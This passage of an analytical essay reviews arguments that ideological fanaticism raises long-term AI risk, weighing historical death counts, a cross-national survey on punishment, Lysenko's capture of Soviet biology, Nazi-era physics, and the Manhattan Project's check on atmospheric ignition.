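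The essay also cites robust evidence that two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states are, but finds only weak evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general. These studies compare forms of government, and fanatical regimes are nearly always undemocratic, so the studies cannot separate the effect of fanatical belief from the effect of dictatorship. The evidence supports the claims that the sacred-value mechanism shapes people's attitudes and that unrestrained rulers make states more dangerous. The essay's broader claim that belief itself makes states more warlike is plausible but less well tested.

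### An obedient AI with a fanatical owner

The essay's central argument about AI concerns three things engineers might align an AI with, and what each would do for a fanatical owner. This argument does not depend on war.

The AI might simply do what its owner currently wants. If the owner is someone like Stalin, successful alignment would then make the outcome worse.

The AI might instead do what its owner would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best-known version of this idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which adds that the person should be more like the person they wished to be. The hope is that reflection would moderate extreme views. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* doubts this and imagines the leader of a theocracy who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. The leader thinks scripture already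 contains the truth, so learning more shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. The leader's wish to be a better person may be a wish to be more devout and unyielding. Learning the truth would also be painful, because the leader would have to see a life's work as a series of pointless crimes. An AI devoted to the leader's interests might conclude that it should change the world to fit the leader's beliefs.

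Much depends on how the AI carries out the idealization. If it adds only the knowledge and reflection that the leader would welcome, the leader may stay a fanatic. If it insists on exposing the leader to evidence and argument, the leader may become more moderate, but would probably not have agreed to the process. The essay suggests that fanatics might be persuaded to agree by the argument that, if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. Yudkowsky offered another reason for hope, which is that building an aligned superintelligence might require so much intellectual humility that a terrorist group able to do it would see the case for including everyone's values. The essay replies that the group could steal the technology, which would not require the same humility.

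Engineers might also align the AI with fixed principles that it follows regardless of what its owner wants. This protects people only if the principles are good, and a fanatical government could base them on a holy book or *Mein Kampf*.

The argument also applies to other cruel owners, but the essay argues that fanatics would be harder to deal with. An earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, contrasts sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, with fanatics, who may think it is right to inflict it on wrongdoers. That category can include most of humanity. Many people with cruel impulses would rather not have them, and selfish people can often be bought off, but someone who regards cruelty as a duty may refuse to change or to be bought off.

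An AI-backed regime might also be permanent. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Protest has never overthrown such a regime at its most fanatical, although communist governments that had softened fell in 1989. AI could prevent each of these endings. Surveillance and automated forces could make protest hopeless, advanced weapons could deter invasion, and life extension or a digital copy of the ruler could prevent a succession, so the regime would never have to pass to a less zealous generation.

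So far the argument covers only what would happen if a fanatic owned such an AI. The essay turns to history to assess how likely that is.

### Counting the dead since 1800

The essay identifies 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. The essay treats fanaticism as at least one of the handful of most important causes in eight of the ten. It attributes the other two mainly to different causes: King Leopold II's rule over the Congo to greed, and the First World War to rivalry between powers.

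They also classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths by motive and by type of regime. These events killed about 253 million people.

| | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, under any regime | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes, with any motive | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes, with any motive | 76 million | 30% |
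| Democracies, with any motive | | under 3% |

Totalitarian regimes have ruled only a minority of the world's people, and for only part of the period since 1800, so their 60% share of the deaths is far out of proportion. But the figures do little to show whether values or regimes matter more, because the two explanations cover mostly the same people and years. Fanatics running totalitarian states caused 138 million of the deaths, while fanatics elsewhere caused 36 million and totalitarian regimes not classed as fanatical caused 15 million.

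The authors did the coding themselves and say that they are not historians. Their test is also generous, because a cause can be among the most important without being necessary. A different nationalist government might still have led Germany into another war over the 1919 settlement, though it is much harder to imagine the Holocaust without Nazi ideology. The "eight of ten" figure also depends on how events are counted and ranked. The list divides the Second World War into three entries, and merging them would leave eight events, six of which involved fanaticism. Adjusting for world population instead would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and lower the figure to seven of ten.

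The essay concedes that fervent nationalism partly drove the First World War, but counts the war as non-fanatical. A study of mass nationalism, rather than fanaticism, might well include the war among its cases.

The starting date also helps the essay's case. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. The Mongol conquests and most of the destruction of Native American societies also came earlier. Profit and conquest would account for many more deaths in a longer record.

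The death count excludes famines considered accidental, the largest of which were Mao's Great Leap Forward, with about 30 million deaths, and the famines in British India, with 25 to 30 million. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s on the view that Stalin deliberately made it worse. Adding 30 million deaths each for the Great Leap and the Indian famines would lower the fanatical share from 69% to about 65% if the Great Leap counts as fanatical, and to about 56% if it does not, so fanaticism would still account for a majority. The democratic share could rise from under 3% to about 12% if the Indian famines count against Britain as a democracy, which is debatable for a colony.

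The count excludes unintended deaths because deliberate killing reveals what people want. Advanced technology might abolish famine and disease, and then how much others suffer would depend on the wishes of powerful people. Althaus made this point to readers who objected that it was circular to choose intentional killings and then find fanaticism behind them. He added that greed and strategy can also motivate intentional killing. The reasoning suits the question of how a movement would use AI, but it is less suited to the question of how careful the movement would be. The count leaves out the Great Leap Forward, a catastrophe that nobody intended, caused by a government that trusted doctrine over evidence about farming. That catastrophe resembles an AI accident under an ideological regime more closely than the Holocaust does.

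### A survey about hell

The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey to find out how many people might want to use AI for extreme cruelty. One question was whether people should create a hell, if none existed, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. To meet the main test, respondents had to rate their agreement at least 5 out of 7, answer "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

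Between 11% and 14% met the test in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The high figures in China, where most people are not religious, suggest that belief in a literal hell is not the only source of such attitudes.

These percentages refer to the 1,084 people who remained after about two-thirds of the sample was excluded. People were excluded if they failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age, or contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved endless pain. Stricter screening, which left 748 people, produced similar but slightly milder results.

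The questions were abstract, and participants who passed the screening still answered inconsistently. In Pakistan, 51% of them agreed with creating a hell, but only 25% also chose "forever" and 10.5% met the full test. Just 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the screening. If the six national samples started at about the same size, fewer than 70 Pakistanis remained, and the 10.5% represents about seven people.

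Comparisons between countries are weaker still, because the British and American participants came from one online platform and those in the other four countries came from another. The platform can matter a lot. On the first, 39% of the Americans were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of an American sample on the second. Some of the gap between, say, Britain and Turkey may therefore reflect differences between the platforms rather than the countries.

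The survey offers some evidence that fanaticism and extreme punitiveness go together. Support for creating a hell correlated with several items that measured fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), such as agreement that some sources of knowledge are always right and beyond doubt, and with sadism (0.25). These correlations are modest, and most of the variation in people's answers had other sources.

People clicking through an online survey may mean little more by their answers than that evil is bad. The essay acknowledges this, but points out that a powerful AI could make acting on a wish almost as easy as stating it. The survey is best read as evidence that such wishes are not vanishingly rare. It cannot show how many people would order an AI to carry them out, or whether any of those people will ever be in a position to do so.

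### Why fanatics might lose

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism is more likely to die out than to conquer the world. It estimates that there are between 500 million and 1 billion fanatics, based mostly on surveys of support for ideological violence, many of which are ten to twenty years old. But fanatics have little power. The three states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern produce only about 0.5% of world output, while liberal democracies produce roughly 75% and host the leading AI companies.

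Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies. Communists, religious fundamentalists and ethnic nationalists tend to regard one another as enemies, and all of them despise moderates. Liberal states can cooperate through shared procedures even when they disagree about policy. Poor judgement adds to fanatics' isolation. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought a reluctant United States fully into the war. ISIS wasted resources defending Dabiq, a town of little military value, because it was the prophesied site of a final battle.

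Talented people leave when they can. Russia has lost many skilled workers since 2022, and more than 70% of Chinese students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering stay in the United States. Doctrine also damages research, although regimes have often protected the fields they need for weapons. This disadvantage could grow as AI improves. A government that insists on an AI that confirms its doctrine might lose to rivals whose AI is better at finding the truth.

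This is a strong case, and a movement that took power in a poor country tomorrow would probably contribute little to frontier AI. But most of these handicaps take years or decades to have their full effect, and the Soviet Union lasted nearly seventy years. If transformative AI arrives within a decade, a fanatical government might build a powerful system before it ruined its own research, or it could steal one.

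A movement also would not need to catch up if it took over a country that was already ahead. The German election results show how quickly a fringe can become a majority in a crisis. War may be the most likely source of such a crisis. In what the essay calls a "crude analysis", more than 70% of the major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during or as a direct result of great-power conflicts. Total war might therefore increase the danger even if it began between moderate governments, because it could give fanatics a chance to take power in one of them.

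According to the essay, fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than others to try to seize power with AI. Ambitious people of all kinds stage coups, and AI might make coups possible with little bloodshed, which would attract plotters who dislike violence. The essay focuses mainly on how much worse the consequences would be if fanatics succeeded.

### Power imbalances and killing by liberal states

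One commenter argued that the essay blames the wrong thing. The Mongols did not need to think their victims evil to slaughter them, and European colonizers would have defeated weaker peoples for material reasons with or without an ideology. In both cases, one side had gained an enormous military advantage. On this view, ideology had little influence, and just as many people would have suffered without it. The commenter made an exception for purges such as Stalin's, which did not benefit even the regime.

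The authors replied that wars are more likely between equals, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when American power had no rival, were among the most peaceful in modern history. They argued that what matters is the values of the dominant power. This period is a single case, and it included the Rwandan genocide and the wars in Congo, but it does show that a great imbalance of power need not lead to conquest. The commenter's second argument is harder to answer. A benevolent power that nobody can restrain may not stay benevolent, so it is safer to spread power out than to rely on good intentions.

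For AI, the two explanations are largely complementary, because an imbalance of power determines who can do harm and values affect whether they want to. The disagreement matters most for policy. Someone who worries mainly about fanatics might welcome a decisive American lead in AI, while someone who worries about imbalance would see that lead as a danger in itself.

Other readers pointed out that confident liberal states have also taken part in mass killing. In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in an anti-communist purge in 1965 and 1966, with American encouragement. Althaus accepted that the United States bore substantial responsibility for this and other Cold War atrocities, but attributed them largely to fanatical anti-communism, which divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. He saw them as failures to live up to liberal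 principles rather than results of those principles.

That answer defends liberalism but somewhat weakens the theory. If anti-communism was fanatical enough to produce massacres, then fanaticism can guide the foreign policy of a stable democracy, and the small share of world output under openly fanatical regimes is less reassuring. The answer also makes fanaticism a very broad category, since almost any mass killing involves people who have come to think their enemies are evil. One reader compared the defence to the claim by some communists that Stalin's crimes were not real communism.

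Althaus replied that the two cases differ in structure. A one-party state that eliminates its class enemies is following its design, whereas American officials had to hide their operations from Congress because they violated the system's rules. Elections, courts and a free press can then expose and correct the abuse. This is a real difference, but in the Indonesian case the correction was largely the release of documents decades after the victims had died. It also depended on the officials responsible being able to lose office and later governments being able to open the files. A government that used AI to make its power permanent could prevent both.

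## Sciences under ideological control

One argument that fanatics would lose an AI race is that doctrine corrupts science. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany are the best-documented tests of that claim. Both suffered ideological capture, in which doctrine rather than evidence decides what a field may conclude. Ideological capture crippled Soviet genetics for much of a generation. Yet Soviet physicists built an atomic bomb in the same years, and German physicists kept using the theories that Nazi ideologues had denounced.

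### How Lysenko took over Soviet biology

In the 1920s, Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world. Their most prominent leader, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about fifty countries for breeding and in 1929 became president of the new Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) traces the field's ruin to a crisis the government created. Stalin forced the peasants onto collective farms at the end of the decade, food ran short, and officials wanted scientists to fix the problem quickly.

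Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promoted a technique called vernalization, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring so that frost could not kill the plants. Chilling does shorten the growing period, but earlier researchers in Russia, Germany and the United States had not found that it raised yields. Lysenko also believed that it changed the plants' heredity, which geneticists already knew was false. In 1929 several senior plant scientists called the method promising and advised thorough tests before farms adopted it, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to use it anyway. Lysenko also promised to produce a new crop variety in two or three years, when geneticists said they needed four or five.

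After the famine of 1932–33, which killed about six million people, the agriculture minister told Vavilov to help Lysenko, and Vavilov did so in good faith. By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took far too much labour and could do harm, because fewer of the seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed enemies, and Stalin, who was beginning his own campaign of terror, believed him. Vavilov lost the presidency of the academy that year, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 members. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

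Even so, biologists went on teaching genetics and criticizing Lysenko until 1948. That April, Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the party's science section, said in a lecture that Lysenko had done damage by suppressing other approaches. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was bound to win because another famine had killed about two million people, and Stalin needed someone to blame and some hope of better harvests. Lysenko was promising 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare from a branching variety that Stalin had personally given him, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800.

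The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Medvedev (2003) recounts in *Stalin och Lysenko* that four days before the meeting opened, Lysenko and the party secretary Georgy Malenkov went to the Kremlin late in the evening to get Stalin's approval for the main speech. Stalin edited the text himself. Kojevnikov writes in *President of Stalin's Academy* that Lysenko's draft was full of talk about class, which had gone out of fashion as Soviet ideology became more nationalist, and that Stalin corrected the political line.

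Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his speech. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four more did later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused, lost his party membership and could not return to science for about ten years. In the autumn of 1948 alone, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors. Borinskaya and colleagues quote an estimate that several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments.

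### Why failed harvests did not correct the doctrine

Stalin could overrule any scientist, but he did not try to settle every scientific question. In the usual Soviet view, experts were competent to judge technical problems, while politicians had a right to intervene in philosophical interpretation. Kojevnikov (2020), in *Games of Stalinist Democracy*, argues that scientists and officials handled disputes with rituals borrowed from party life. In a "disputation", people could disagree publicly about a question the leadership had not yet decided. A congress closed the question, and the losers then had to "disarm", or give up the argument. Lysenko ran the August session like a congress. He prepared it so quickly and quietly that most of his opponents outside the academy did not know about it, and Rapoport heard of it only by chance. After the session, anyone who defended genetics was seen as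 a member of a defeated faction rather than a scientist with a different opinion.

These rituals could also rescue a science. Followers of the linguist Nikolai Marr, who taught that language depends on social class, spent 1949 driving out their critics, modelling their speeches on Lysenko's. In April 1950 Arnold Chikobava, a Georgian opponent of Marr, got a meeting with Stalin. The newspaper Pravda then opened a debate on linguistics, and Stalin himself contributed an article against Marr's school. Soviet linguists returned to the methods used abroad. Kojevnikov thinks Lysenko's case became so famous because it suited the critics of communism, and that most other ideological disputes did less harm or none. This kind of control seems to affect the pace of research unpredictably, depending on the ruler's judgement, rather than slowing it steadily.

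Soviet agriculture should have been a fairly good place to test a theory, since there is a harvest every year. *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, by the historian David Holloway (2017), explains why the test failed. The geneticists' hybrid varieties depended on deliveries of fresh seed to collective farms across a chaotic countryside, while Lysenko's methods were simpler and implied no criticism of collectivization. Officials monitored the results very poorly. Stalin had declared that practice was the true test of theory, but this principle was used to blame biologists for the failure of his farm policy.

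Lysenko also got credit for his opponents' successes. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, used genetics to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the August session, Luk'ianenko attributed the wheat to Lysenko's biology. Good harvests therefore counted as evidence for the doctrine, even though poor ones were blamed on sabotage.

Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years, and in 1952 a botanical journal published an attack on his theory of species. But Stalin died in 1953, and Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises about harvests. Genetics returned fully to Soviet teaching and research only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, nearly thirty years after vernalization had failed.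 *Human genetics in troubled times and places* recounts that the state confined Medvedev, who had written a history of the Lysenko affair, in a psychiatric hospital.

### The physics purge that never happened

Party philosophers had long attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", meaning that the theories seemed to make reality depend on the mind. Within months of Lysenko's victory, the education ministry and the Academy of Sciences were planning a national meeting of physicists for March 1949. The organizing committee held 41 sessions. Much of the conflict was about status. Physicists at Moscow University resented the better-funded members of the Academy. The draft resolution accused leading physicists, many of them Jewish, of grovelling to the West or spreading idealism. The committee had already printed the invitations when the party Secretariat postponed the meeting, which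 never took place.

In the popular account, the bomb saved Soviet physics from ideological control. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear project, is said to have warned its political chief, Lavrenty Beria, that the meeting would delay the weapon, and Stalin is said to have called it off, saying they could always shoot the physicists later. The remark is poorly sourced. A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* connects it with the cancelled meeting, but TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb* connects it with occasions when Beria wanted to arrest scientists, and says only that Stalin "reputedly" said it.

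Kojevnikov rejects the whole story. He found no document to support it, and no sign that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision. Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb and was in no position to make demands. Nor could anyone safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy would harm correct physics. Kojevnikov instead credits a quiet bureaucratic manoeuvre. Dmitry Shepilov, the head of the propaganda department, sent the Secretariat a short note saying the meeting was badly prepared and should be postponed, without suggesting a new date. Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences and Nikolai Vavilov's brother, was apparently present on other business when the Secretariat agreed.

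Holloway still finds the bomb story plausible, though he accepts that no document confirms it. He points out that leading nuclear scientists wrote to Beria in 1952 about an article attacking quantum mechanics, arguing that the article would damage physics teaching and so the atomic project. By then, however, they had a working bomb to strengthen their argument. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) also connects the physicists' long defence of their theories with the history of Soviet nuclear weapons. Time magazine reported during the campaign itself that Moscow had left its physicists alone because it needed them for the bomb, but had now begun to discipline them too.

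Kojevnikov better explains how the meeting was stopped, because Shepilov's note exists and Kurchatov's warning is undocumented. But his account of the motives is also partly guesswork, and the bomb could have mattered without a dramatic conversation. He himself notes that the accusers left physicists on the nuclear project alone. In 1937, by contrast, the secret police executed Lev Shubnikov, a 36-year-old pioneer of low-temperature physics, as Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* (2010) recounts. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, from a meeting in January 1946, shows Stalin offering scientists country houses and cars. But geneticists were not saved by the decree that raised salaries and research funds across the sciences two months later.

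Physics might have survived the meeting anyway. The draft resolution did not ban relativity or quantum mechanics, and Kojevnikov expects it would have changed who held the best posts rather than what they could teach. Unlike in biology, Stalin never ruled on the science itself.

After Stalin's death, when signing a critical letter had become less dangerous, the protected physicists helped the biologists. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's domination of biology. They included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, and Yuli Khariton, the scientific director of the main nuclear weapons institute. Soviet physics institutes set up genetics laboratories over the next two years. In a letter held by the National Library of Medicine, Tamm told Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, that he had begun lecturing on Crick's work in 1956.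 Other geneticists worked under the heading of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. According to an article reposted on Libmonster, Kurchatov helped draft a decree in 1958 that presented biology as part of nuclear engineering. The next year the Academy of Sciences opened a centre for molecular biology but called it the Institute of Radiation and Physicochemical Biology to hide its purpose from officials.

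### German physics and the uranium project

The Nazi government began by removing Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors, under a law of April 1933. Attacks on scientific theories came mainly from a group of physicists led by the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. They wanted a "German physics" (Deutsche Physik) based on experiment, and denounced relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish.

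The best-known target of the Deutsche Physik movement was Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, who was not Jewish. In 1937 the newspaper of the SS, the Nazi party's elite guard, called him a "white Jew". The campaign kept him from getting a professorship in Munich, which went to Wilhelm Müller, an aerodynamics specialist with no standing in theoretical physics. But Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared Heisenberg in 1938 after an investigation and advised him to keep research results separate from the person and politics of the researcher. In effect, Heisenberg could use relativity as long as he did not praise Einstein. At a debate in Munich in 1940, supporters of Deutsche Physik had to concede that relativity and quantum mechanics were part of physics.

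Exempting a useful field from doctrine is called compartmentalization. In Germany it was incomplete, since Müller kept his chair and the exiled scientists did not return. Still, by the time the war made nuclear physics important, the ideologues had lost most of their influence over it.

The belief that ideology stopped a German bomb owes much to Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that investigated German nuclear research. In *Alsos* (1947), he blamed the failure on Nazi dogma and the complacency of German physicists. The historian Mark Walker disputes this in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). German scientists knew that uranium-235 or plutonium could in principle make a bomb, and Walker considers their laboratory work roughly comparable to the Americans' until the winter of 1941–42. The German army then reviewed the project and decided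 it could not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. Work continued with fewer than a hundred scientists, many of them part-time. The Manhattan Project eventually employed more than 100,000 people and built whole factories to separate uranium and make plutonium. Germany would have had to do the same under air attack, while short of labour and materials.

Walker's explanation fits the timing better. The army made its decision after Deutsche Physik had already begun to lose, and a government that had never heard of the movement might reasonably have decided the same thing. Persecution may still have mattered because of the people it drove away. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, which helped persuade the British government that one was feasible during the war. If they had stayed in Germany,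 the army might have received a similar calculation, but it is much more doubtful that it would have found the factories and the money.

### What the dismissals cost

Some university departments lost many researchers in the dismissals of 1933 and others lost few or none, for reasons unrelated to the departments' performance. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to estimate how the losses affected German science.

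*Quality Matters* (2010) studied doctoral students in mathematics, a field that lost about 18% of its professors. It compared students in departments that lost professors with students elsewhere, before and after 1933. A fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors made its students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 percentage points less likely ever to become full professors.

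Established scientists were more resilient. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) examined physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department made them less productive, even when the colleagues were outstanding. But in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger found that departments as a whole suffered. Dismissing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings to Allied bombing. The bombed departments caught up after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

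Germany's rivals gained some of what it lost. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger measured part of this gain in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) by comparing American patents in the specialities of chemists who had fled to the United States with those in the specialities of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists also analysed the fields of all dismissed chemists, whether or not they reached America, and again found a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés had drawn into their fields, rather than from established inventors becoming more productive.

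These studies measured effects on papers, careers and patents, and none measured the effect on a weapons programme. They suggest how quickly a purge would slow AI development. The country would immediately lose the work of those who left, but their remaining colleagues might do about as well as before, and the damage to students would take years to show. If a movement took power five years before transformative AI arrived, the slowdown in its country's research would therefore depend mainly on how many researchers it drove out and how good they were. If those researchers joined a foreign laboratory, worldwide progress might slow very little. The purge would still change who finished first. It would also change how carefully they worked if the loss of talent turned a comfortable lead into a close race.

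AI may also make expelled experts easier to replace. Nazi Germany had no substitute for the mathematicians it dismissed. But as AI does more of the work of building new AI systems, a government that drives out half its researchers may lose much less than half its research capacity, if it keeps its chips and its best models.

### Which science AI safety would resemble

The history gives limited support to the view that doctrine would slow AI. Lysenko could dominate biology partly because a failed harvest had many possible causes besides his theories. A ruler can usually see much sooner whether an AI system works, for example by checking whether it can write a working program or find the flaw in an enemy's network. Rulers who want those abilities have a strong reason to leave the engineers alone, as Himmler eventually did with Heisenberg. Doctrine would probably do more damage in fields where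 AI's results are harder to check, such as economic forecasting or social policy advice.

AI safety research contains both kinds of work. Much of it aims to make AI systems follow instructions reliably, which even a fanatical government would want. A dictator has particular reason to fear an AI that obeys someone else or no one. These governments would probably protect this research as they would bomb physics, which would reduce the risk of accidents but not of deliberate misuse.

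Research into rare or hidden failures is in a position more like that of genetics in the 1930s. Suppose a safety team finds signs of a hidden fault in a new model and asks for two more years of work, while a rival group says it can fix the problem in six months. The evidence is ambiguous, the leadership wants the rival's answer, and the team's request implies that the leader's timetable was a mistake. If the system later malfunctions, the rival can blame sabotage or a foreign cyberattack, and might be right. If nothing goes wrong for a year, the leadership may conclude that the warning was false, although the danger might appear only when the system gains more power.

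Nuclear power shows that a regime can protect a science while suppressing discussion of its dangers. Soviet physicists had money and prestige, but according to Holloway, the state kept the safety of nuclear power plants out of public debate. The scientific elite constantly assured the public that the plants were safe, until a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Ideology was only part of the reason. By the 1980s few Soviet officials were zealots, and any government or company that depends on a technology may prefer experts who say it is safe. A movement makes the problem worse when it treats warnings as evidence of disloyalty, because the people best placed to see a fault then have more to lose by reporting it.

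Scientists can also use a state's dependence on them to protect others. The physicists who signed the letter against Lysenko could speak for geneticists because the state needed them, and AI engineers whom a regime could not easily replace might have similar influence. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, used his standing to argue for open debate about the dangers of technology, and published that argument abroad in 1968. But the physicists' letter came seven years after the August session, and Lysenko kept much of his power for another nine. Soviet biologists could return to genetics after that delay, whereas a safety team trying to stop the release of a dangerous AI system might have only weeks.

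## Weapons projects in total war

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists in California had to judge whether the weapon they were designing could destroy all life on Earth. They worked for an elected government with no official doctrine about physics and could argue freely among themselves. But their country was at war, their work was secret, and they feared that Nazi Germany was ahead of them. The Manhattan Project therefore gives some idea of how total war affects the handling of a dangerous technology when no ideological movement controls the science.

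### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had brought the group together at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and five others among those present. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, and the group was discussing whether its heat could also force light nuclei to fuse, which would make a much larger explosion. Teller pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen, and that two nitrogen nuclei can fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough, the reaction might heat the air next to it and spread around the world.

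Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe stayed and worked on the problem. In an interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuaded Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned.

The calculation compares how fast the burning air gains energy with how fast it loses energy. Each fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts, far more than any chemical reaction. The hot nuclei pass some of this energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and the reaction dies out as long as this ratio is above 1.

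Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin deliberately exaggerated the danger in a secret 1946 report, LA-602. They assumed, for example, that any two nuclei that touched would react. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. Only bombs far larger than those then planned could have produced the most worrying temperatures. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the fusion rates with a new accelerator, though for security reasons nobody told them directly why the rates mattered. The rates were lower than the report had assumed.

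LA-602, written after the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs, expressed less confidence than Bethe. It said that expecting a spreading reaction was unreasonable, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made more work "highly desirable".

### The story of Compton's threshold

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a Sunday magazine that Compton had set a limit on the acceptable risk. According to Philip Ball in Nautilus, the project was to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller.

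Probably no one set such a limit. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. He also said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Ball notes that many of the quotations from Compton in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

The story has lasted partly because people would like to believe that a responsible official set a limit on the risk and held the project to it. Even that limit would have needed defending, because a three-in-a-million risk to the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. As far as anyone can tell, the scientists only asked whether the disaster was physically possible, decided that it was not, and carried on.

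### What the check lacked

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously when other teams might have dismissed it. But secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people judging whether the bomb was safe to build badly wanted it for their country. Ord also argues that a handful of scientists from one nation had no right to decide for everyone else whether the check was good enough.

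Good physicists can make large mistakes. In 1954 the Los Alamos laboratory expected its Castle Bravo test to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as large because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

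Ord concludes that nobody could have been 99% sure that the ignition calculation contained no major error. Even if the chance of a serious error were only 1%, and the chance of ignition given such an error were one in a thousand, the total risk would be one in 100,000. That is more than three times the limit in Buck's story, however reassuring the calculation was.

*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an online essay, defends the scientists, noting that some of the best physicists of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together. The ignition report is also more trustworthy than the Bravo estimate because it assumed the worst about nitrogen and still found a margin, whereas the Bravo designers made their best guess about lithium and got it wrong. Bethe (2020), a reposted essay from 1946, supports the report's result with independent reasoning. It compares the air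 around a bomb with the inside of a star, where nuclear reactions are more frequent but still so slow that the sun would take millions of years to use up its carbon.

That essay used no secrets, and any physicist could have looked for a flaw in it, but it appeared after the first test. The wartime check could have had similar scrutiny. Ord suggests two measures that would have worked even in secret: a second team to study the problem separately, and a "red team" to make the best possible case against going ahead. Neither would have delayed the bomb much. The war explains why the project didn't publish its reasoning, but it is a poor reason for not asking a few more cleared physicists to look for flaws in it.

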